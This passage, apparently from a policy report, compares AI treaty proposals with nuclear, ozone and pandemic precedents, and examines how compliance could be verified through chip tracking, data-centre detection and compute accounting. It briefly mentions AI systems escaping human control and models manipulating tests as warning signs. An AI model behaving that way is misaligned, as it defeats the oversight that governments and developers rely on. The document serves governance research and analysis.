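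The NPT took even longer. Ireland raised the idea at the United Nations in 1958, but the superpowers didn't seriously negotiate draft treaties until 1965. One obstacle was the question of whether NATO allies, especially West Germany, might share control of American nuclear weapons. States signed the treaty in 1968, and it entered into force in 1970.

Negotiators of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty saved some time by leaving the details of inspections to later agreements between each country and the IAEA. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a precedent for keeping technical details out of an AI treaty. Part of the work was therefore done after the signing, and the first full safeguards agreement took effect in 1972. Negotiators could leave these details for later only because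 an inspectorate already existed, and AI does not have one yet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the treaty and the IAEA as a pair, in which the treaty contains the promises and the agency checks them.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement shows that even a disaster may not lead to fast agreement when governments disagree about who should pay. The World Health Assembly adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO, more than five years after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed millions of people. Governments had left the hardest question to a later annex, under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens and get fair access to the vaccines, tests and medicines that others develop from them. The agreement can't open for signature until the annex is ready.

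At a September 2026 meeting, delegates were still discussing how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases would take part (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Positions were converging, but a few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. In October, one of the Pandemic Agreement's architects publicly warned against delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). Governments now aim to finish the PABS annex by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). At least 60 countries must then ratify the agreement before it enters into force.

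Sharing the benefits of AI could run into similar trouble. Governments that don't build frontier models may refuse to accept restrictions or hand over information unless they get access to the technology. If negotiators put safety and benefits in one package, agreement on the easier parts may have to wait until the hardest part is settled.

### How agreements ended or frayed

An agreement reached quickly still has to last as long as the danger it addresses. The Washington Naval Treaty lasted about 13 years. A copy of the text at the National Library of New Zealand shows that it would run until at least the end of 1936, and that any member could end it then or later by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty expired for all members at the end of 1936, the earliest date allowed.

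The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. It had no end date, but either side could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The United States left in 2002, after President George W. Bush argued that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states, and that relations with Russia had changed since the Cold War. A government could make a similar argument for leaving an AI treaty if a third country were catching up.

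North Korea used a similar clause in the NPT. It gave notice in 1993, reversed its decision before the notice period ended, and withdrew in 2003. Many states don't recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. No other member has left. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty. India and Pakistan went on to build nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them.

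Members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention can cheat without leaving it, because the treaty has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. This was worse for its rivals than an open withdrawal, such as the American one from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, because they got no notice and kept restraining themselves without knowing that the Soviet Union was not.

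Detailed inspections don't guarantee that a treaty will last either. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had an elaborate verification system. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of violations, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Verification depended on both governments' continued support, which over half a century of nuclear arms control hadn't secured. The United States and China have no comparable history to build on.

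No country has withdrawn from the Montreal Protocol. As substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals became cheaper and more countries joined, most members had less to gain by leaving. The gain from leaving an agreement to limit AI could instead grow every year, if better chips and algorithms made it easier for a country to exceed the limit and overtake the rest.

### Whether it takes a crisis

Leicht thinks the lesson for AI is that it is nearly impossible to create meaningful international rules before powerful AI is developed and deployed, and he gives three reasons.

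First, the main powers lack incentives to agree. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty and needs little from other countries on AI. Verification would require the United States and China to reveal information about models they increasingly treat as strategic assets. Smaller countries have little leverage over either, and their governments often know less about AI.

The second is that governments disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht's example is an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. It put India in the second tier and split the European Union's members between tiers. He argues that governments that understood AI's importance would have bargained hard over their places, but most barely reacted.

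Governments will repeatedly change their minds about AI while they negotiate, so an early compromise may be worthless by the time they can sign it. The European Union's AI Act began as a technical law on a marginal subject. When AI became politically important, heads of government took over from the specialists, reopened earlier compromises, and nearly let the law fail.

The second argument should weaken as governments learn more about AI, but the third may become stronger, because each new discovery gives governments another reason to renegotiate the text. The historical cases partly support Leicht. The NPT was signed 23 years after the bombing of Hiroshima, and the naval powers limited ships that admirals had long understood.

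States have sometimes acted earlier, though. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, they agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit when no one had yet put any there. They adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer before anyone had published evidence of the ozone hole. The convention required little at first, and the treaty banned something that neither superpower badly wanted. These precedents suggest that states could agree early on AI warnings and test methods, but they give little reason to expect an early limit on the most capable models.

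Several writers therefore expect progress only after something goes wrong. In *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis, and points to the two world wars, Hiroshima and poison gas in the trenches. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. In a crisis, leaders have to decide quickly, and opponents find it harder to block a decision. Chatham House gives Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis as examples.

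Looking only at institutions that exist makes crises seem more productive than they are, because it leaves out the crises that produced nothing. Even some of the successes were very slow. Armies used poison gas on a large scale in 1915, but it took until 1993 for states to sign a convention with a full ban and inspectors to enforce it. The four crises below differed greatly in the preparations that came before them and the demands that followed.

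| Shock | What already existed | What governments had to accept | Time to an adopted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | No agency or treaty | Inspections, and punishment without a veto | Baruch Plan failed; 11 years to the IAEA's statute |
| Ozone hole, May 1985 | A convention, a working group and a target date | Cuts in chemicals that industry could replace | 2 years 4 months |
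| Chernobyl, April 1986 | The IAEA and its guidelines | A duty to warn | 5 months |
| Covid-19 pandemic, March 2020 | The WHO and its health regulations | Sharing pathogens, data and vaccines | 5 years 2 months, annex unfinished |

Preparation seems to help states agree quickly, but it can't be the only factor, because the WHO and binding health regulations already existed before Covid-19. What governments are asked to give up seems to matter at least as much. States agreed on a warning system within months of Chernobyl, but an AI disaster might not lead them to agree as quickly on limiting AI development.

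Leicht and Chatham House both accept that a crisis is a poor time to start designing institutions. Chatham House concedes that past crises haven't reliably produced good governance, and expects the outcome of a future one to depend heavily on the technical and institutional work done beforehand. Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning because its negotiators sidelined expert advice under political pressure to punish Germany. He prefers the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a model, since it dealt with one danger from one country and won Chinese and Russian support. The United States left the deal after three years.

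Leicht wants researchers to keep short, modular proposals "in the drawer", so that leaders at an emergency summit can adopt one part without accepting the rest. He also wants governments that might host or mediate such talks, such as Switzerland, Qatar and India, to learn about AI now. A fair number of proposals already exist, but they disagree too much to be a good guide for leaders who would have two days to choose a threshold for regulating models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals whose lowest thresholds, measured by the computing power used to train a model, differed ten-thousandfold.

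A more serious objection to relying on a crisis is that the first one might be irreversible. The world could learn from Chernobyl because the damage, though terrible, was limited. An AI system that had escaped human control, or a pathogen designed with AI, might leave no chance to negotiate afterwards. Waiting works only if an early accident is bad enough to change governments' minds but limited enough to survive, and no one knows whether such an accident will come first. An incident that a company can fix by shutting down a service, as OpenAI did in July 2026, may be too small to persuade anyone.

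Governments might not need a disaster to act. Chesterman notes that in mid-2026, cybersecurity concerns following the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model showed signs of changing governments' willingness to act. A public demonstration of what a model can do may frighten governments without hurting anybody, as a successful test of a new weapon can. It is uncertain whether that would be enough for them to accept real sacrifices, because in the cases above governments responded fastest when they had to give up very little.

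Some preparations are worth making on either view. Officials can draft a warning agreement, exchange contact details and agree on what counts as an emergency without knowing what the first crisis will be. But the IAEA needed years to train inspectors and to develop and test equipment, so a government that wants to check compliance with an AI limit during a crisis would have to start paying for them well beforehand.

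## Which agreements have been designed, and whether they could be checked

A government that wanted an AI agreement in a hurry would have plenty of drafts to choose from. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions for the Institute for Law and AI, a research group. They sorted the proposals into seven models by what the institution would do:

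- establish the scientific facts, as the UN's climate panel does
- build political agreement and set norms, as the G7 tries to do
- coordinate national policies and regulation
- enforce standards or restrictions
- keep the international situation stable and respond to emergencies
- carry out joint research
- distribute benefits or access to the technology

Even the least demanding of these proposals faces obstacles. Critics quoted in the review point out that scientists had assessed the climate together for almost two decades before governments set up the climate panel. Researchers studying digital technologies also often can't get the data they need from companies.

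Most of the detailed designs combine several models. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, similarly expect overlapping institutions to emerge instead of a single AI agency.

### What states would have to do

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, proposes four institutions, the first of which is domestic regulation. Developers would have to tell their government before a frontier training run and show that the risks are acceptable. They would also have to protect their model weights, let auditors see what their data centres are running, and submit finished models for testing before release.

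An International AI Agency would then check that each country's rules meet a common standard. Belfield would build it from the existing network of AI safety institutes, starting with joint model tests and piloting data centre inspections only in the last phase. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, would give states a reason to submit to the agency, because a state without certified rules could not import advanced chips. In the fourth institution, the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs together. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the end of that project.

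Belfield's plan depends on control of the chip supply. Each sensitive good that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. But a ban on imports puts the most pressure on countries that would struggle to build frontier AI anyway. It puts little pressure on the United States, which controls many of the exports, and the pressure on China falls as Chinese factories improve. Belfield also expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

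Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would let developers train a model with more than a set amount of computing power only under close oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the company's security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

The institutes would often have to decide on weak evidence. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's test results considerably, and the UK's institute said in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe. A model that does poorly on a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Scholefield and colleagues report that one researcher wants tests so convincing that a bad result would justify a pause,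 while others want developers to prove that a model is safe before they continue. If a result were inconclusive, training would go on under the first rule and stop under the second, so negotiators would have to settle who bears the burden of proof.

The strictest design is the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. States would have to ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. They would also have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed limit.

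States would also have to move any group of more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), or the equivalent, into monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Research that brings superintelligence closer, or makes compliance with the treaty harder to check, would become illegal. The United States and China would form the first executive council. If somebody still seemed about to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage the project or, as a last resort, attack its data centres.

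The treaty is broad because Scher and colleagues think narrower ones would not gain enough time. They think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. In November 2025 they believed their treaty was technically sufficient, but they admit that the political will for it doesn't exist. The clause on military action may be the hardest to accept, because members would promise in advance not to retaliate against a proportionate strike. A government that thinks the danger is small has little reason to make that promise.

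In a two-part article for the legal website Just Security, Craig Martin and Michael Kelly propose a design centred on the two leading states, the United States and China. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both. In the race models, restraint is rational only if both sides fear a disaster enough, so the argument may convince a government that already worries about losing control of AI more than one that mainly worries about losing the race. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) proposes constraining how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that states can verify and independent auditors can check.

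All of these designs need some way to check compliance. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on states being able to tell whether others are complying.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

Inspectors would have to keep track of new chips, find existing ones, and make sure that chips at monitored sites are used within the rules. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals on these three tasks and finds that they focus more on monitored sites than on bringing all the chips into them.

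New chips are the easiest to track, because few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging to a data centre. If inspectors couldn't track a factory's output, the members could halt its production.

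A chip could help show where it is after delivery. Trusted servers at known places would send it a message and time the reply, which the chip would sign with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that American export officials could periodically request such checks, which would use features that advanced chips already have. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill that would require location checks on exported chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think the chips would probably need better protection against tampering before a government could rely on these checks against a hostile state.

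Existing chips are a bigger problem. By the estimates Koopmanschap and Barten use, the world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of them to an owner and could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. But inspectors also need to know where the chips are. Epoch AI, a research group, has located sites holding just 15 percent of the total, although it looked only for large sites and relied on public sources.

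Governments' decisions about chip sales now will affect how hard an agreement is to check later, because sales to small owners add to the number of places inspectors would have to visit. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers and offering them access over the internet instead, so that the chips stay in a small number of large data centres.

The next step is for each state to declare its data centres and admit inspectors, who would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately wherever governments grant access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as usable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of audit, designed to catch active deception, is not yet feasible.

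Analysts can look for undeclared sites by searching satellite images for large cooling plants and electricity records for heavy, constant use. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least 10,000 H100 chips (about 10 megawatts) are mostly detectable, and that smaller ones are much harder to find. This threshold comes from a single study of public data, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a government that deliberately hid its sites might conceal some that are considerably larger.

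A strict limit on training runs is harder to check than a loose one. Suppose an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Ten thousand of them would reach the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty, 10²⁴ operations, in about three days. Two of the eight proposals ban only runs above 10²⁷ operations, which the same chips would need about eight years to reach. Inspectors could enforce the higher limit by concentrating on very large sites, but to enforce the lower one they would have to account for almost every chip, which is why the treaty covers groups as small as 17 chips. Negotiators may therefore be tempted to choose a limit they can check, even if they suspect that dangerous systems could be trained with less computation.

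### Checking what a training run did

Counting the chips in a data centre doesn't show what they have been used for. Scher and Thiergart suggest having the operator record every job and prove enough of the record to rule out a violation.

For example, a data centre with 20,000 H100s has 14.4 million chip-hours available in 30 days. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million. If the operator can prove how it used slightly more than half of the hours, too few remain for such a run. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a run takes only about 700,000 chip-hours, so the operator has to account for more than 95 percent of the month's total. Unexplained hours also add up, since a developer can spread a run over several months.

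Inspectors could check the record by rerunning a random sample of jobs to see whether the results match. They would do this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order", and its builders would first have to convince both Washington and Beijing it was secure.

Another method is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. Training a large model across several groups requires moving a lot of data between them, while using a model to answer questions requires little. Engineers could probably impose the limit with small changes to existing technology. Inspectors wouldn't have to see any code, but they would need access to the building to confirm that the limit was in place.

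*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the connection between a data centre and the outside world. For everything that passes through, it would record the time and a digital fingerprint, which is a short code that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal what they contain. If inspectors later asked about a computing job, the operator would have to show that it matched the recorded fingerprints. Inspectors could then check whether the operator had declared the job honestly, but they would need another way to determine whether the job was allowed. The device is still a schematic design.

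Limits on research are harder still to check, because researchers don't need a data centre until they test an idea. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors check training runs for new methods and examine the training data. But the methods for proving which data went into a model need more work, and such reviews would cover only monitored chips. Scher and colleagues would also rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. That is few enough to track, but tracking them would mean watching scientists who have done nothing wrong.

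### Protecting secrets, and how long the research would take

Some of these methods exist mainly to protect secrets. An inspector who sees a company's code or weights might pass them to a rival, and that risk may concern the company's government as much as the company.

To test a finished model, designers propose that both sides approve a test program and run it inside a protected part of the chip, where the tester can't see the weights and the developer can't alter the test. The same technology could help show that the tested model is the one the developer actually uses. Simple versions were close to ready in 2024, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

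A more ambitious design would add a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor would compare the chip's memory with the declared job and report only whether they match, and a protective case would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They thought the vast majority of the other methods they studied would need years of research.

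Few people have been doing that research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) reports grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for secure processors of this kind and an expected $2–10 million in 2025 for related hardware. At 2025 prices, $4.1 million would buy about 130 H100s. The paper recommends running pilot projects first, then having intelligence agencies or other expert attackers try to break the devices before they are manufactured in quantity. AI agents can now do much more of the engineering than when these estimates appeared, so the early work may go faster, but building secure hardware and installing it around the world will still take time.

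Governments can make up for missing technology by granting more access. Inspectors with daily access to the chips need less specialized equipment than inspectors who have to check them from abroad. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that states with enough political will could verify many kinds of agreement, even if they needed one very soon. A government that refuses access until privacy-preserving technology is ready would delay verification by several years.

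### What a limit should measure

Most proposals limit training compute because governments can measure it before a model exists. Developers have to obtain the chips and electricity first, and officials can measure both. A limit on compute also leaves small companies and most university researchers unaffected.

But a model's capability depends on more than compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability each year to a third of what it was. On that trend, a 10²⁴ run could achieve after three years what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, and after five years what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered about two years' worth of improvement by itself, according to the same research.

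Negotiators could respond by lowering the limit. Some researchers in Scholefield and colleagues' review want to revise it every couple of months, while one draft treaty requires a meeting at least once a year. Lowering the limit keeps it meaningful but makes violations harder to detect. If a dangerous training run needs 10,000 chips today, the same trend would cut that to about 1,100 in two years, well below the size that satellites can reliably find. The alternative is to restrict research into better algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose, which is among the hardest things to check.

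Measuring things other than compute doesn't help much. The number of parameters in a model (the values adjusted during training) tends to rise with compute but is harder to monitor, and there is no agreed measure of training data quality.

A limit on abilities would address people's fears more directly. For instance, a treaty could ban systems that can copy themselves without human help or carry out cyberattacks above a certain level. Finke thinks such limits may be possible but points out that nobody has yet defined one that developers couldn't get around. Governments would also disagree about which abilities are too valuable to give up. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, when the dangerous system already exists.

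A limit could also use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. To calculate perplexity, a tester takes the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next, finds their geometric mean and divides 1 by the result. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. This is the same perplexity as if the next word were always one of four that the model rated equally likely.

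Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure because it improves when a developer finds a better algorithm. It is also a single number that changes gradually as models get better, so negotiators could set a limit slightly beyond the best current model. The parties would need to test models on the same text, keep that text out of every developer's training data, and adjust for differences in how models divide text into pieces.

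But perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software without making it any better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would therefore encourage companies to shift their efforts to training that doesn't lower perplexity, much as OpenAI's restriction on Astra shifted computing power to other models.

Developers might also game the measure. That risk may be tolerable among companies that let outsiders examine their models, but it is harder to accept between governments that suspect each other of cheating. Perplexity could still be a useful warning sign alongside a compute limit that inspectors can apply before training and ability tests that they can repeat afterwards.

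### How a limit would end

A government will be more willing to accept a limit if it knows how the limit might end. Finke considered several conditions for relaxing a limit and judged them mainly by whether they would track the real danger, leave states enough freedom and be easy to verify.

A fixed date for lifting the limit is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. Progress in safety research is a better guide, but it is hard to define. Finke describes a trial in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful material, and nobody succeeded in all ten test cases. If a treaty had set 3,000 hours of such testing as its standard, its members would then have relaxed the limit. But when the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded in all ten cases within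 five days.

Finke therefore recommends starting with the limit and working out the conditions for relaxing it later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose those conditions. They would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. This gives researchers time to find out what safety requires. But it also lets a member that no longer wants the limit escape it easily, by rejecting whatever the organisation proposes and then refusing an extension.

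Members could leave earlier, in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke derives that period from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. Members would need to be out of the agreement before the data centre is finished. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, while the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre takes twelve. Finke chose the shorter period and notes that it would have to shrink if construction became faster. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

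Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and either give up its large groups of chips or make them permanently unusable. They mainly fear that a member will leave to race, while Finke is more concerned about members who remain bound as an outsider catches up. Four months' notice would give the other parties little time to respond if the United States or China left. But neither is likely to sign a treaty that requires it to disable its best data centres when it leaves.

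Two rivals may also be unable to sustain a pause for five years. Finke's agreement limits only compute, so better algorithms could make the permitted runs more than 200 times as effective by the end of the term. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) identifies a further problem by modelling two countries that pause and monitor each other. The pause can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But as the world's computing power grows, a secret project could reach the frozen frontier in less and less time, leaving the other country less time to respond.

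In Gan's example, cooperation can last until month 18.9. If both countries also carry out matching safety research and can verify it, the limit moves to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8. The exact months depend on numbers that Gan had to assume. The more useful result is that cooperation lasts longer when monitoring costs less or when chip production is capped, since a cap slows the growth that makes the pause fragile. A leading country that pauses also stays ahead for longer than its initial lead suggests, because part of a follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and this slows as the gap closes.

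### A pact between governments that don't trust each other

The United States and China could refuse to negotiate because neither trusts the other to comply. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman argues that they don't need trust. Wagman, who previously chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, proposes that the two governments give up on a general limit on the pace of AI development and agree in advance on when to slow down or stop.

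The two countries would draw up a list of warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more attempts by models to manipulate tests, or sudden increases in the use of compute. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, both countries would slow or stop certain steps before reaching it. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. Discovery only has to be likely enough, and the consequences serious enough, to make complying a better choice than cheating.

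Wagman is right that a pact doesn't need trust, but the more each side thinks it could win by cheating, the more reliable the checks must be. Suppose a government gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 30 if the others catch it. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 25 percent, which inspections of large data centres might well achieve. Now suppose the government believes that a secret lead would decide the contest for good, and values it at 1,000. With the same penalty, the chance of detection would have to exceed 97 percent.

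Some warning signs are also much easier to see than others. Other countries can notice a huge new data centre, but only the developer knows how much of its research is done by AI. When METR reviewed Anthropic, outsiders couldn't see most of the evidence, even though the company had agreed to the review. A pact of this kind would probably need evaluators who work inside the companies and whose findings the other government has some reason to believe, but giving them that access would again raise the problem of protecting secrets.

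### What could be running, and when

The table gives estimates of how soon each design could start working, based on the readiness of the methods it needs. The times are measured from the day the main governments decide to go ahead and give inspectors access.

| Design | Within one year | Within three years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's four institutions | National reporting rules, joint model tests, a register of new chips | Data centre audits, random checks on chips | An agency that controls access to chips, the allied joint project |
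| Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty | Shared audit methods, voluntary audits | Compulsory audits in a few states | Tests that can reliably show whether a model is safe |
| Scher and colleagues' compute cap | Declarations and first inspections of the largest sites | Most large sites under constant monitoring, first secure processors | Control of small groups of chips, reliable checks on research |
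| Martin and Kelly's constraints on development | Common reporting by developers | Independent audits | Confidence that nobody is working outside the audited process |
| Finke's five-year limit | A limit for declared sites, staff for the new organisation | Draft conditions for relaxing it | Agreed conditions, by year five |
| Wagman's agreed brakes | A list of warning signs | Checks on compute and on some model tests | Checks on how much research AI does by itself |

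These are judgements, and some are generous. Past treaties have taken about four years from the first talks to entry into force, so anything that needs a new binding agreement could easily end up in the last column. The first column mostly contains steps that governments can take under existing law or through an informal understanding.

Inspectors could probably start checking the largest declared sites in the United States and China within a year if both governments wanted them to. Those sites are known, the method is simple, and the two countries would mainly need to agree on who may enter and what they may see. Becoming confident that no one is training a dangerous model at a smaller, undeclared site would take much longer, and might become impossible if the computing power needed to train one keeps falling. An early agreement could therefore slow the largest projects while leaving each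 government unsure what the other was doing elsewhere.

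## What the UN, summits and multilateral treaties have delivered since 2023

Governments have usually agreed on AI much faster than the roughly four years a broad treaty takes, mostly by promising very little. The table compares their main efforts since 2023 by who joined, what members have to do, how long it took, and what changed at AI companies.

| Effort | Who joined | What they have to do | Time taken | Clearest change at an AI company |
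|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023 to 2026 | 28 countries and the EU at first, over 80 countries by 2026 | Nothing binding | Months for each declaration | Several developers published safety frameworks |
| G7 Hiroshima process | The G7, and about 20 organisations in the first round of reports | Follow a voluntary code | 5 months to the code, almost 2 years to the first reports | Public reports on safety practices |
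| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories by June 2026 | Protect human rights, once it is in force | About 4 years by June 2026, and not yet in force | None known |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | Nothing beyond taking part | 10 months from resolution to first report | None known |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | Cooperate and help run the organisation | 1 year from proposal to signature | None known |
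| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Nothing binding | Weeks at most | None directly |
| Paris Call | 9 countries and 9 companies on one list | Keep voluntary promises | 7 weeks after the Call for Control | Promises of outside testing and shutdown mechanisms |

### Summits and voluntary promises

The British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China signed its declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The signatories agreed to study the risks together but accepted no limits or inspections. The summit also led to a regular international report on AI safety, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

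The Seoul summit of May 2024 had more effect on companies. Sixteen developers, including Zhipu AI from China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework setting the threshold at which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that threshold. Each company could choose its own threshold, and nobody could penalise a company that ignored it.

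Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in February 2025, just before the deadline they had accepted in Seoul, so the promise probably influenced them. The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI is weaker, because both had already published similar frameworks in 2023.

At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. China signed, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. A stronger text might have won over Britain but made the United States even less willing to sign.

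In February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at the summit in New Delhi. It relied on voluntary initiatives and gave much more attention to spreading the benefits of AI than the 2023 Bletchley declaration had. Roughly three times as many countries endorsed it, but they agreed on less about the dangers of frontier models. Scott Barrett's theory predicts this kind of broad but shallow agreement.

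The G7 governments began the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that October. The code includes commitments on testing, security and reporting what a system can do. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, collects reports from companies on how they follow the code. About 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, published the first reports in April 2025.

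The reports make it easier to compare companies, but each company still decides what to reveal. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a May 2026 update that added more data sources to the reporting system. It also notes that G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted at their summit in Évian, France, a month later.

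The G7 leaders did discuss frontier AI there, and invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), they asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. They also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models. This could reward cooperation, since Washington can withhold access from countries that don't cooperate, but it could also make allies reluctant to press for rules Washington opposes.

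The United States doesn't reject every multilateral statement on AI. At a June 2026 summit of Pax Silica, the US initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, it joined 34 other countries in signing a statement that favoured economic growth.

### The binding treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries and is separate from the European Union. Governments negotiated the treaty for roughly two years and made trade-offs to reach consensus, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). Irish Tech News lists the negotiators as the 46 members, the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Japan and Israel but not China. The Council of Europe adopted the text in May 2024 and opened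 it for signature that September.

The convention deals with AI's threats to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, a party must apply the convention to AI used by public authorities and by companies acting for them. It must also address the risks from other companies' AI, either by applying the convention's rules to those companies or by taking other suitable measures. An American government that ratified the convention could therefore try to meet this second duty with measures much lighter than the EU's.

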